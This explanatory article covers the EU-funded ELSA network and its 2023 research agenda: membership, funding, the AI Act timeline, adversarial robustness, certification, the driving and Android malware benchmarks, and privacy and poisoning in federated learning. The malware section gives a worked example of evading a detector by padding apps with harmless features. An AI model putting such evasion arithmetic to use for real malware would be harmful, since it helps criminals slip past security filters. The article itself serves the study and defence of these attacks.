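# The ELSA Strategic Research Agenda for Secure and Safe AI

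## The network and its 2023 agenda

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) was a network of universities, research institutes and companies that the European Union funded from September 2022 to August 2026. Its members studied how machine learning systems fail, whether by accident or under attack, and how engineers and public authorities can prevent these failures. Mario Fritz, a computer scientist at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, coordinated the work. The network set out its programme in *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI*, a 52-page Strategic Research Agenda dated 31 August 2023. The agenda names three "grand challenges", ties each to practical applications with public benchmarks (shared tests for comparing methods), and adds a case study of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

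ELSA was one of the EU's "networks of excellence", which pay existing groups, rather than new laboratories, to follow a common research programme, exchange staff and students, and work with firms. The networks are meant to overcome the fragmentation of European AI research. According to the European Commission's *Networks of Excellence*, the EU has put more than 100 million euros into such networks for AI and robotics, and there are now nine.

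### Members and money

ELSA grew out of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a pan-European network of AI researchers that dates from 2018. It took its three pillars from ELLIS: research programmes, local research units, and a programme for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022) lists 26 founding members from eight countries.

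| Country | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Finland | University of Helsinki |
| France | National Institute for Research in Computer Science and Automation (Inria), Valeo.ai, Yooz |
| Germany | CISPA, Max Planck Society, European Molecular Biology Laboratory |
| Italy | Italian Institute of Technology, National Interuniversity Consortium for Informatics, Polytechnic University of Turin, Universities of Cagliari, Genoa, Milano, and Modena and Reggio Emilia, Leonardo, Pluribus One |
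| Spain | Computer Vision Center, PAL Robotics |
| Sweden | KTH Royal Institute of Technology |
| Switzerland | École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne, ETH Zurich, NVIDIA |
| United Kingdom | Universities of Birmingham, Lancaster and Oxford, The Alan Turing Institute |

Six of the founders are companies, one for each application area in the agenda.

The launch announcement put the network's funding at 10 million euros. According to ELLIS, this consists of about 7.5 million from the EU, whose grant was 7.43 million, and 2.5 million from the United Kingdom and Switzerland. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, divides the members in the same way, listing a coordinator and 18 participants separately from seven partners, all of which have Swiss or British addresses.

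The project was originally to last three years. In its report on the period to February 2024, in CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, the network asked for at least one more year. Engel (2025) reported in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026* that the Commission had granted twelve more months, to 31 August 2026. By 2025, researchers had acknowledged ELSA in more than 220 papers, and the network had given twelve start-ups and small firms 60,000 euros each.

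Fifteen more members from eleven ELLIS units joined in 2025, according to CISPA's *15 research institutions and universities join ELSA* (2025). Four are in Lisbon: the Institute for Systems and Robotics, the Instituto de Engenharia de Sistemas e Computadores, the Instituto de Telecomunicações and the Instituto Superior Técnico. The Friedrich Schiller University and the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry are both in Jena. The others are the Czech Technical University in Prague, Graz University of Technology, Johannes Kepler University's Institute for Machine Learning in Linz, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, the IDEAS Research Institute in Warsaw, the Ukrainian Catholic University in Lviv, the University of Freiburg, and the ELLIS units in Alicante and Delft.

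### Three challenges and six use cases

Five researchers edited the agenda: Plamen Angelov (Lancaster), Battista Biggio (Cagliari), Fritz, Antti Honkela (Helsinki) and Dimosthenis Karatzas (Computer Vision Center). They based it on three internal project reports, one per grand challenge. Ambra Demontis, Angelo Sotgiu, Maura Pintor and Biggio led the report on technical robustness and safety. Honkela led the one on privacy and infrastructures. Angelov, Dmitry Kangin, Umang Bhatt, Karen Yeung and Rotem Medzin led the report on human oversight, which added legal scholarship to a mostly technical agenda.

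The resulting grand challenges are:

- **Technical robustness and safety**: models that keep working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions.
- **Robust private collaborative learning**: ways for several data holders to train models together without exposing personal data or letting a saboteur spoil the result.
- **Human agency and oversight**: models that people can understand, and institutions that can correct or stop them.

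Six "use cases" turn these into tasks. ELLIS Freiburg's *What is ELSA?* gives an academic and an industrial lead for each.

| Use case | Grand challenge | Task | Leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous driving | Robustness | Camera perception in unexpected conditions | Max Planck Society, Valeo |
| Cybersecurity | Robustness | Detection of Android malware as it evolves | National Interuniversity Consortium for Informatics, Pluribus One |
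| Health | Collaborative learning | Joint analysis of genomic and clinical data | European Molecular Biology Laboratory, NVIDIA |
| Document intelligence | Collaborative learning | Answering questions about sensitive documents | Computer Vision Center, Yooz |
| Robotics | Collaborative learning; human oversight | Robots that learn from people and protect their data | KTH, PAL Robotics |
| Multimedia | Human oversight | Detection of deepfakes and manipulated media | University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, Leonardo |

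In CISPA's *ELSA publishes strategic research agenda*, Fritz also argued that society should invest at least as much in the security of AI as in its further development.

### Threat models, proofs and openness

Machine learning normally aims for a low average error on data that resemble the training data, but an attacker searches for the input on which the system does worst. A malware filter that catches 99 out of 100 malicious files gives little protection if a criminal can work out why the hundredth got through and build every later file the same way.

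The ELSA Strategic Research Agenda starts from the threat model, an explicit statement of what an attacker and a defender can do. Calling a system "robust" has no definite meaning without a threat model to specify what the system is robust against. A threat model also lets researchers try to prove that a whole class of attackers must fail. Where absolute security is out of reach, the agenda adds risk analysis to identify the threats relevant to the application. It notes that many laws likewise require only appropriate protection.

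The preference for proof comes from experience with the alternative. Engineers often harden a system by trial and error against the attacks they know. Someone then finds a new attack, the engineers patch again, and any earlier promise about the system lapses. The editors call this an arms race and name three kinds of formal guarantee that can take a system out of it:

- Certified robustness proves that no change to an input within a set limit can mislead a classifier.
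- Byzantine-resilient training tolerates a certain number of participants who misbehave in arbitrary ways.
- Differential privacy puts a ceiling on what the result of a computation can reveal about one person, whatever methods a future attacker may have.

The ELSA Strategic Research Agenda also concedes that every proof assumes a formal model of the attacker, which may be unrealistic, so researchers must keep attacking systems to measure the practical danger. A system that satisfies the proof may perform too badly to use. The fallback is then systematic testing, which can never cover every case a self-driving car will meet, together with older safety engineering such as redundant components and monitoring. The desired properties also conflict. The agenda cites research in which increasing robustness reduced fairness and increasing privacy reduced transparency, and it calls on theorists to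 establish what can be achieved before regulators set impossible requirements.

These concessions limit the argument but don't refute it. A proof ends the race between attackers and defenders only for attacks within its threat model, and an attacker who goes outside that model restarts the race. But the defender then knows which attacks the proof covers, which they could never learn by trial and error.

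The editors are less guarded about openness, which they call "not negotiable". They take cryptography as their model, since specialists there publish algorithms so that others can look for flaws, and this has improved security. They also see two risks in depending on closed systems. A company that hosts a language model on its own servers can read every query, which threatens the confidentiality of European users and, in time, the EU's digital sovereignty. Engineers who build a product from closed components also cannot easily establish how the whole product will behave.

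The cryptographic analogy is weaker than the other two arguments because a published model has no equivalent of the secret key that keeps a published cipher safe. An attacker with a copy of the model can study its internals. The editors treat this full access as an attack scenario when they discuss privacy tests, but they do not weigh it against the benefits of openness.

The ELSA Strategic Research Agenda's reasoning applies most readily to existing systems, because a threat model is far easier to write for a deployed chatbot than for a machine nobody has built. Its case study of language models has one sentence on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and wider societal risks. It says these matters "deserve attention" but focuses on "the imminent risks of the current technology", such as leaks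 of personal data and hidden instructions that hijack a chatbot. The network has not kept strictly to this focus. ELSA's slides from April 2026 list a panel on "Loss of Control" at a workshop of the EU's AI Office as part of its policy work.

### MLTrustOps

A proof about a model does not cover the data pipeline that feeds it or the software around it. ELSA proposes to cover these with MLTrustOps, an extension of MLOps, the practices companies use to run machine learning in production. MLOps is a cycle of six steps, none of which includes a security or privacy check: prepare the data, train the model, package it with everything it needs to run, validate it on separate data, deploy it, and monitor it.

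MLTrustOps begins before the cycle does. Developers write down the legal, ethical and practical requirements, analyse possible attacks and misuse, and turn the results into measurable criteria. Three additions to the cycle then apply those criteria:

- **Data and training.** Developers clean the data and choose training methods that build in robustness, fairness or privacy. Tools that explain a model's decisions help them see what it has learned.
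- **Testing.** They copy two habits from software engineering. A unit test tries the model alone against the threats on the list, and an integration test tries it inside the larger system, alongside other components.
- **Monitoring.** After release, operators watch for attacks, malfunctions and distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model now meets. The aim is a quick reaction and recovery.

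For a malware filter, the requirement might be a minimum detection rate on files that criminals have padded with harmless code. The team would train the filter on padded examples, test it on new ones, test it again after connecting it to the app store's other checks, and then track its detection rate each month. The editors add that developers should scan the underlying software libraries for ordinary vulnerabilities, and that systems need spare sensors or a second decision-maker in case of unforeseen failures.

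The proposal is a framework, and the agenda includes no trial of it. The framework's testing stage depends on automation that the editors admit still needs research.

### The AI Act, in draft and in force

MLTrustOps starts from a set of requirements, some of them legal. The most important legal one, the EU's AI Act, was still a proposal in August 2023. ELSA described its four risk tiers. The draft banned applications with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring by public authorities. It allowed high-risk applications, such as recruitment software and medical devices, if they passed an assessment before release and met requirements on equality, transparency, robustness, safety and security. Low-risk applications such as chatbots only had to disclose that they were machines, and all other applications had no obligations.

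The tiers survived into the final law, which the EU published in July 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, among them social scoring, emotion recognition at work and untargeted scraping of facial images. Lawmakers also added a chapter on general-purpose models, the category that includes large language models. In 2026 they amended the law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives this timetable:

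| Date | Rules that take effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models, governance, most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement starts |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions from the 2026 amendment, chiefly on AI that makes sexual images without consent; transparency duties for certain content generators already on the market |
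| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test environment |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in listed fields |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI inside regulated products |

The robustness requirement that gave ELSA's research much of its legal point therefore takes effect fifteen months after the network's funding ended.

One cause of the delay was the late arrival of technical standards. The editors had observed that the draft relied heavily on such standards and on certification from private bodies, and they called the effectiveness of both unknown. Under the adopted law, a high-risk system that follows an official "harmonised" standard counts as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. The European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and, by October 2026, had published one such standard, on quality management.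 The effectiveness of the standards was therefore still unknown eighteen months after the first deadline. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, instead criticises the law as overregulation that places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and dismisses the 2026 changes as "more cosmetic than real".

### The Benchmarks Platform

ELSA's own tool for checking systems is the ELSA Benchmarks Platform, a website that has been running since June 2023. Researchers register, download the data for a use case, develop a method and submit it, and the platform displays the results. According to CORDIS, all six use cases had data and metrics online by February 2024.

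Each competition has its own ranking rules, because a single accuracy figure would hide the properties emphasized in the agenda. In one track of the Android malware competition, whose rules appear in *DeepTrust* (2025), the winner is the detector that catches the largest share of malicious apps after an attacker has altered the apps themselves. Ties are broken first by the catch rate on unaltered malware, then by the fewest false alarms. Only detectors that wrongly flag at most 1 percent of harmless apps may compete, since otherwise a program that flagged every app would win.

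Methods are harder to rank on privacy, since almost any of them can gain accuracy by giving up some privacy. The agenda proposes fixing the level of privacy and comparing accuracy at that level, on the grounds that the law treats privacy as a hard constraint.

ELLIS Freiburg still presents the platform as open for registration and submissions. In the outlook of its April 2026 slides, ELSA does not name an organisation that would run the platform after August.

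### Revision, successors and outside assessment

ELSA (2023) promised constant updates when it deposited the agenda in a public archive, and the April 2026 slides still list a revision for 2025. No revised version has appeared. The archive record is for version 1.0, and ELLIS Freiburg refers readers to the 2023 text. A sister network, ELIAS, published an agenda in *ELIAS Pathways to Responsible and Sustainable AI* (Sebe, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, 2025).

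The EU's six AI networks had begun to write part of their research agendas jointly. They issued their first common agenda in September 2023, as AIoD's *The Joint Strategic Research Agenda (SRA)* (2023) announced. The 2024 edition sets out nine research challenges and adds safe and reliable foundation models, the large models on which developers build other systems, as a priority. The European Commission sees it as a possible basis for its own research funding and for national programmes.

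ELSA's slides list several follow-on projects and bids but no direct successor to the network. ELLIOT, a Horizon project, works on general-purpose models that handle several kinds of data. ELLE, a proposal to the EU's Marie Curie programme, was in negotiation in April 2026. Another Horizon bid was under review, and a German bid was in preparation. The network also had an advisory role in a planned European frontier AI initiative.

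The main outside assessment, by the European Court of Auditors (2024), covers the Commission's work on AI as a whole since 2018 and includes an overview of the excellence networks. It concluded that the EU had had little success in developing a European AI ecosystem, had coordinated poorly with member states, and had not monitored investment systematically. According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find*, the auditors also found that no EU body coordinated the projects, so the EU paid for three separate AI taxonomies. The Commission set up the networks to fix this kind of fragmentation. The joint agenda partly addresses it for research priorities, but gives nobody the authority to stop the EU from funding the same work twice.

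## Robustness: driving cameras and Android malware

The first grand challenge concerns robustness. Engineers can check a model's robustness in two ways, and ELSA's editors found serious faults in both. Formal verification produces proofs, which the editors prefer, but it does not scale to large networks and covers only disturbances that can be described mathematically. Attack-based testing works on almost any model, but it usually overstates robustness and can fail without warning.

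Attacks can overestimate a model's robustness, while verification can underestimate it. A successful attack proves a weakness and a successful proof establishes robustness, but a failure of either is inconclusive, because the attack may have been poor or the verification method too crude. Suppose a verifier certifies 40 of 100 images and the best available attack breaks 30 others. The model is then robust on between 40 and 70 of the images, since neither method has resolved the remaining 30.

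This uncertainty also affects the law. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, including protection against manipulated inputs and poisoned training data, but it sets no numerical threshold and prescribes no test. It also largely does not cover ELSA's two robustness use cases. Cars come under separate EU vehicle-approval rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account, and the Act does not list malware filters among its high-risk uses.

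### Attacks that fail silently

Most attacks on image classifiers use the model's gradient. The attacker calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's error, changes all the pixels slightly to increase that error, and repeats this until the label changes. The attack can fail because of a bug, a badly chosen step size or too few repetitions. The tester then sees an unchanged label and records the model as robust.

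Researchers at Genoa, Cagliari and Pluribus One, all ELSA members, worked with colleagues in Montréal to measure how often the attacks themselves are at fault. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks against the same image classifiers with the same cap on queries. It also recorded the best result each attack found during its run, since many implementations return only the last one.

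Their score compares each attack with an imaginary best attack, which for every image uses the smallest successful change that any of the 102 programs found. For each attack they plot the model's remaining accuracy against the size of the permitted change and take the area under the curve, so a stronger attack has a smaller area. If ρ is the model's accuracy before any attack and ε₀ is the size of change at which the imaginary attack fools it on every image, the score is

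(ρε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the best attack).

With an accuracy of 0.9, ε₀ = 1, and areas of 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 1.

Only a few attacks consistently did well. Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors, some of which stopped attacks from running properly, and different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results. A published robustness figure can therefore depend on which software library the tester used. AttackBench reduces this problem but can't remove it, because its hypothetical best attack is limited by the programs in the collection.

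### Certification by randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is the main certification method that works on large networks. It treats the network as a black box, so it doesn't require analysing the network's millions of parameters. The system makes thousands of copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label.

In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee for this procedure. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the image by less than

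R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Distance here means the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90 percent of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

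The proof works because a small shift of the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, a shift of length r lowers the winner's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). In the example, both reach 50 percent at r = 0.64, and beyond that the label could flip.

The system can only estimate pA and pB by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, an engineer who wants 99.9 percent confidence can certify a radius of only about 1.9 at σ = 0.5. More noise would extend the radius but make the images harder to recognise.

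The method scales to ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues certified correct answers on 71 percent of its test images within a radius of 0.5, by using a separate model to remove the noise before classification. According to CORDIS, ELSA's researchers had also reported progress by February 2024 on more efficient certification methods that apply to more kinds of system.

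But a radius of 0.64 is tiny. Turning a single pixel from black to white moves an image by √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the certificate. Snow changes thousands of pixels, glare can hide a whole region, and a photograph from another city has no original to measure the distance from. ELSA's editors therefore want certificates for "semantic" changes such as lighting or the movement of an object. This is feasible where a few numbers describe the change, as with a rotation or a shift in brightness, because a proof can cover a range of those numbers. Nobody has such a description for the change to an unfamiliar city, so the driving use case relies on tests.

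### Driving cameras

The driving use case covers two tasks. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class such as road, car or pedestrian, and object detection draws a box around each object. ELSA set four criteria for judging a model:

- resistance to natural disturbances, such as sun glare, a dirty lens or bad weather
- performance in new domains, such as another city or a different camera
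- detection of objects that belong to none of the classes it has learned
- knowledge of its own uncertainty

The fourth criterion matters because a car that can estimate its own uncertainty can slow down or alert the driver when that uncertainty is high. The editors name two families of methods for estimating uncertainty. Bayesian methods consider many plausible versions of a network and use the disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty. This takes a lot of computation, which is a problem for a car's limited onboard computers.

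Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of labels. The engineer runs the model on perhaps 1,000 labelled images that were not used in training, and finds the score that the correct label reaches in 90 percent of them. For each new image, the system then lists every label that reaches this score. The list will contain the correct label about 90 percent of the time if the new images resemble the 1,000. The guarantee does not hold in a snowstorm, when the driver most needs it, because the new images no longer resemble those used to set the score.

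Valeo's AI laboratory tested segmentation models on these points in the BRAVO Challenge, which it ran on ELSA's platform. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle et al., 2024) describes six sets of test images. Two contain real photographs, one of fog, night, rain and snow, and the other of objects rarely seen on a road. For the other four, the organisers altered street scenes from Cityscapes, a standard driving dataset. They added raindrops to 500 images, light flares to 308 and strange objects to 656, and gave the road and pavement random backgrounds in 329.

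A model receives one score for known classes, which combines accuracy with the quality of its confidence estimates, and another for spotting unknown objects. The final BRAVO Index is the harmonic mean of the two, which punishes a model that is good at only one. The challenge drew nearly 100 submissions. These are the best results of each team that trained only on Cityscapes, with the strongest of the organisers' baselines:

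| Model | Known classes | Unknown objects | BRAVO Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-OOD | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| PixOOD | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| Ensemble | 64.3 | 58.2 | 61.1 |
| SegFormer-B5 (baseline) | 45.3 | 49.2 | 47.1 |
| PhyFea | 66.3 | 22.5 | 33.6 |

PhyFea came second on known classes but finished below the baseline overall because it missed so many strange objects. Across all submissions, scores on known classes and strange objects were practically uncorrelated.

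The winners, from Eindhoven University of Technology, started from DINOv2, a network trained on a vast collection of images to extract general visual features. They added a single simple layer to turn those features into labels. When they replaced DINOv2 with a network of the same size trained on the much smaller ImageNet, the index fell from 69.9 to 54.1. A more elaborate final stage labelled slightly more pixels correctly, but its confidence estimates were so much less reliable that the index fell from 76.1 to 64.5.

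Vu and colleagues were most surprised that more driving data did not help. In a second track, teams could train on up to seven datasets, and the best index was only 62.6. The comparison with the first track is weaker than it looks because the Eindhoven team has no result in the second. But PixOOD's developers entered both tracks and scored 61.2 with one dataset and 60.8 with several.

The result also complicates ELSA's plan to compare models trained on identical data. The entrants trained on the same Cityscapes street scenes, but the winner's advantage came from the images DINOv2 had been trained on earlier. Those images may have included snow and stray animals even if Cityscapes did not.

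Even the winning model is far from safe. A confidence threshold low enough to keep 95 percent of its correctly labelled pixels also lets through 39 percent of its mislabelled ones. When the model is set to catch 95 percent of the pixels that belong to unknown objects, it also wrongly flags 13 percent of the ordinary ones. The challenge also did not test attacks, although the editors list physical and digital attacks among the dangers to self-driving cars.

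UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) kept the test images and added a track for models trained only on synthetic scenes. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a separate competition, goes beyond cameras on cars to include drones, walking robots, and sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

### Why malware detectors age

In cybersecurity the attacker is always present. Machine learning serves as a first filter for the many Android apps that need checking every day. DREBIN, a widely used detector from 2014, unpacks an app without running it and records which features are present, such as permissions, calls to the operating system and web addresses. Each feature has a weight, positive if it is typical of malware and negative if typical of harmless apps. DREBIN adds up the weights and flags the app if the total is zero or more.

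The weights go out of date as apps change. In *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022), Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues trained DREBIN on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next two years. After ten months, the average malicious app had a negative score, so the detector classified it as harmless. To find the features responsible for the decline, they multiplied each feature's weight by the rate at which the feature was becoming more or less common in malware. Google's web address had a weight of −0.44 because it was typical of harmless apps, but malware was increasingly using it. Other features had large positive weights but were disappearing from malware. About 100 of the 465,608 features caused most of the decline.

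More recent detectors also become less accurate on newer apps. *Moirae* (2026) tested a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 and found it 92 percent accurate on apps from 2017 but 62 percent accurate on apps from 2021. Researchers long overlooked this problem because they mixed apps from different years in training and testing, so detectors could train on apps newer than the ones they were tested on.

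The same arithmetic makes evasion easy. A criminal can't remove the code that does the damage, but can add harmless code whose features have negative weights. In the 2014 version of DREBIN, three harmless-looking features had weights of −0.60, −0.46 and −0.44. Adding all three would take a malicious app from a score of 1.4 to −0.1, and the app would still do everything it did before.

### The malware competition

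ELSA's Cagliari group built a benchmark around both weaknesses and ran it as a contest at a security conference in 2025. The aim, according to Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, in *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, was to find detectors that need less constant retraining. Entrants trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, nine harmless ones for each malicious one, and the organisers tested on apps from 2020 to 2022. There were three tracks:

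- **Feature-space attacks.** The attacker edits the list of features directly, with up to 25, 50 or 100 changes. They know which features the detector uses and can see its confidence score as often as they like.
- **Problem-space attacks.** The attacker alters the app itself, which must still work, and knows neither the model nor its features.
- **Drift.** Nobody attacks. The detector faces four successive sets of 25,000 apps each.

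The drift track uses a measure called Area Under Time, which Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues introduced in 2019. It starts from the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of malware that the detector catches. For F1 scores f(1) to f(N) in N successive periods,

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1.

A detector that scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in successive periods has averages of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55 for neighbouring periods, and the mean of these gives an AUT of 0.70. A detector with a steady score of 0.7 would have the same AUT, so the measure reflects overall performance but not how fast it is declining.

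*DeepTrust*, by the team that won the feature-space track, gives these results. The middle columns show the share of malware caught.

| Detector | No attack | 100 feature changes | Altered apps | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78% | 19.9% | 78% | 0.782 |
| SecSVM | 75% | 5.4% | 12% | 0.771 |
| SVM-CB | 75% | 2.3% | 5% | 0.760 |
| C-PCT | 60% | 0.2% | 36% | 0.616 |
| DREBIN | 77% | 0.0% | 4% | 0.793 |

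SecSVM is a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. SVM-CB, which Angioni and colleagues designed to lose accuracy more slowly over time, caps the weights of the least stable features. C-PCT is a neural network that learns from new data in stages, with training designed to preserve its earlier correct predictions. DeepTrust's figure for altered apps comes from its developers' own test because it was not an official entry in the problem-space track.

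DeepTrust puts each app through a series of checks by two neural networks, both trained on manipulated examples. Alone, the more robust network caught only 12.4 percent of malware after 100 changes, and it raised more false alarms than the rules allowed. Together, the two networks caught more malware and raised fewer false alarms. DeepTrust's developers explain that an attacker cannot tell which network produced the score, which makes it harder to improve a disguise step by step.

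That explanation is also a reason for caution, because a defence that confuses one search method may fail against another that targets each network in turn. If so, the test failed silently in the way ELSA's editors describe. Even if the result is accurate, the winner missed four out of five malicious apps after 100 feature changes.

### Does resistance to attack slow ageing?

ELSA's editors hoped the benchmark would show whether a detector that resists deliberate changes also copes better with the natural evolution of malware. The competition produced little evidence that it does. DREBIN, which detected no malware after 100 feature changes, coped best with natural evolution. SVM-CB was designed for that problem but did worse than DREBIN. However, five detectors are too few to establish a pattern.

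*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on seven detectors over three years and found the two kinds of robustness "largely orthogonal". Training on manipulated apps raised a variant of AUT only from 26.7 to 29.5 out of 100. Monthly retraining on 400 newly labelled apps raised it to 49.8 but left the detectors almost as easy to fool as before. Retraining also partly undid the protection that detectors had gained from training on manipulated apps. Including both new and manipulated apps in every update avoided this and kept the detectors current and hard to fool.

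Drift is more likely to affect resistance to manipulation than the reverse. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) used apps from 2008 to 2020 and found that detectors withstood manipulation less well as the gap between training and test years grew. Retraining on all earlier years reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. The attacks edited only lists of features, so the effect on working apps may differ. The practical answer to ELSA's question is that operators need both defences and have to keep renewing them.

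### Conflicts between the goals

A detector or a driving system may also have to be private, fair and explainable. Three studies that ELSA's editors cite show how these goals come into conflict with robustness and with each other:

- **Robustness and fairness.** Han Xu and colleagues showed in 2021 that training on manipulated examples can widen the gaps in accuracy between classes. The model becomes more robust on average, while the classes it already found difficult suffer most.
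- **Privacy and fairness.** Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported in 2019 that differential privacy reduces accuracy most for groups with little data. The method limits the influence of each individual example, and a small group has few examples from which the model can learn.
- **Privacy and explainability.** Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick found in 2021 that explanations of a model's decisions can help an outsider work out whether a person's record was in the training data.

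Ruta Binkyte, Mario Fritz and colleagues argued in 2025 that causal methods can ease many of these conflicts. Ordinary training uses any pattern that predicts the answer, including accidental ones, while a causal model is meant to use only the factors that produce the outcome. For example, a link to Google does not make an app harmless, and DREBIN's reliance on such clues made it quick to age and easy to fool. A detector that classified apps by what they do to a phone should stay accurate for longer and be harder to fool.

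The paper supports its argument with existing examples but does not prove that the conflicts disappear in general. To use causal methods, researchers need to know which factors cause which outcomes, and they can rarely establish that from ordinary data. Causal methods also can't give a small group more data, so most of the harm that differential privacy does to such groups would remain.

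## Private joint learning: business documents and health data

The second grand challenge concerns data holders who need each other's data but can't exchange it. A hospital may have too few patients with a rare cancer to train a good model, and privacy law may stop it from pooling its records with those of other hospitals. The usual solution is federated learning, in which a server sends a model to each participant, who trains it on local data and returns an update, a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates and begins another round. ELSA's editors prefer the broader term "collaborative learning", which also covers cases where there is no central organiser or where participants have different goals.

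### How updates and models leak

Federated learning keeps records on each participant's own systems, but the model updates sent to the server can reveal those records. For example, a simple model might multiply each input by a weight and add a constant. Training it on one record changes the constant by an error term and each weight by that error term times the matching input. If the constant changes by 0.5 and three weights change by 2, 0 and 3.5, the server can divide the weight changes by 0.5 to recover the record's values, which are 4, 0 and 7. Real updates combine many records, so attackers search for a set of records that would have produced the same update.

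The finished model also leaks information about its training data. *Reconstructing training data from document understanding models* describes an attack that recovered invoice amounts of up to six digits. Membership inference attacks only try to determine whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. Models tend to do better on records they were trained on, so an unusually confident correct answer suggests that the record was one of them. Membership can itself be sensitive, since being in a cancer dataset reveals that a person had cancer.

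### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits all such attacks at once. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, M a training procedure that involves chance, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair and every S. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails, often 1 in 100,000.

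If δ is zero and an attacker starts with even odds that a person's record was in the data, seeing the result can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. The attacker's certainty can therefore rise to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73 percent for ε = 1, 98 percent for ε = 4 and 99.97 percent for ε = 8. In theory, a budget of 8 allows an attacker to become nearly certain, though known attacks usually achieve much less certainty.

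Training software meets the definition in two steps. It clips each person's contribution, for example by shrinking an update of length 2 to a limit of 0.5, and then adds enough random noise to mask a contribution of that size. The noise reduces accuracy, and how much depends on who adds it. A trusted server can add it once, to the total. If the participants trust nobody, each must add enough noise to hide their own update. With 100 participants, the total then contains ten times as much noise, because independent noise grows with the square root of the number of sources.

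Secure aggregation avoids most of this loss. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together, so the server learns only the sum. Each of the 100 participants then has to add only a tenth as much noise. According to ELSA, one open problem is that secure aggregation works only with a finite range of numbers, which makes it harder to choose the noise.

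### Saboteurs

A participant can also ruin the shared model by sending false updates, which Byzantine-resilient training is meant to withstand. Suppose four hospitals send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a fifth sends a false update of 100. The mean is 20.8, so the fifth hospital controls the result if the updates are averaged. Using the median instead gives 1.0, even if the false update is a million.

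ELSA's editors consider this fairly easy when all participants have similar data, want the same model and don't care about privacy. Two difficulties arise when they don't fit that description:

- **Unusual data.** If the fifth hospital treats only children, its honest update might be 5.0. The median ignores that update just as it ignores an attack, so the model may work badly for children.
- **Secure aggregation.** The server sees only the sum, 104. It can divide by five to get the mean, but it can't find a median without the separate updates.

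The second difficulty is that the two halves of the grand challenge conflict. The server has to inspect individual updates to catch a saboteur, but protecting privacy means keeping those updates hidden from it. The agenda calls for efficient methods that handle unusual data, different goals and privacy together.

### Paying data owners

Participants may also refuse to join if the model isn't worth the privacy they lose. The editors want to compensate them according to their contributions, and mention the Shapley value as a way to measure these. It averages what a participant adds over every order in which the group could have formed. Suppose Firm A's data alone improve a model by 20 points, Firm B's by 10, and both together by 24 because the data overlap. A adds 20 points if it joins first and 14 if it joins second, an average of 17. B adds 10 or 4, an average of 7.

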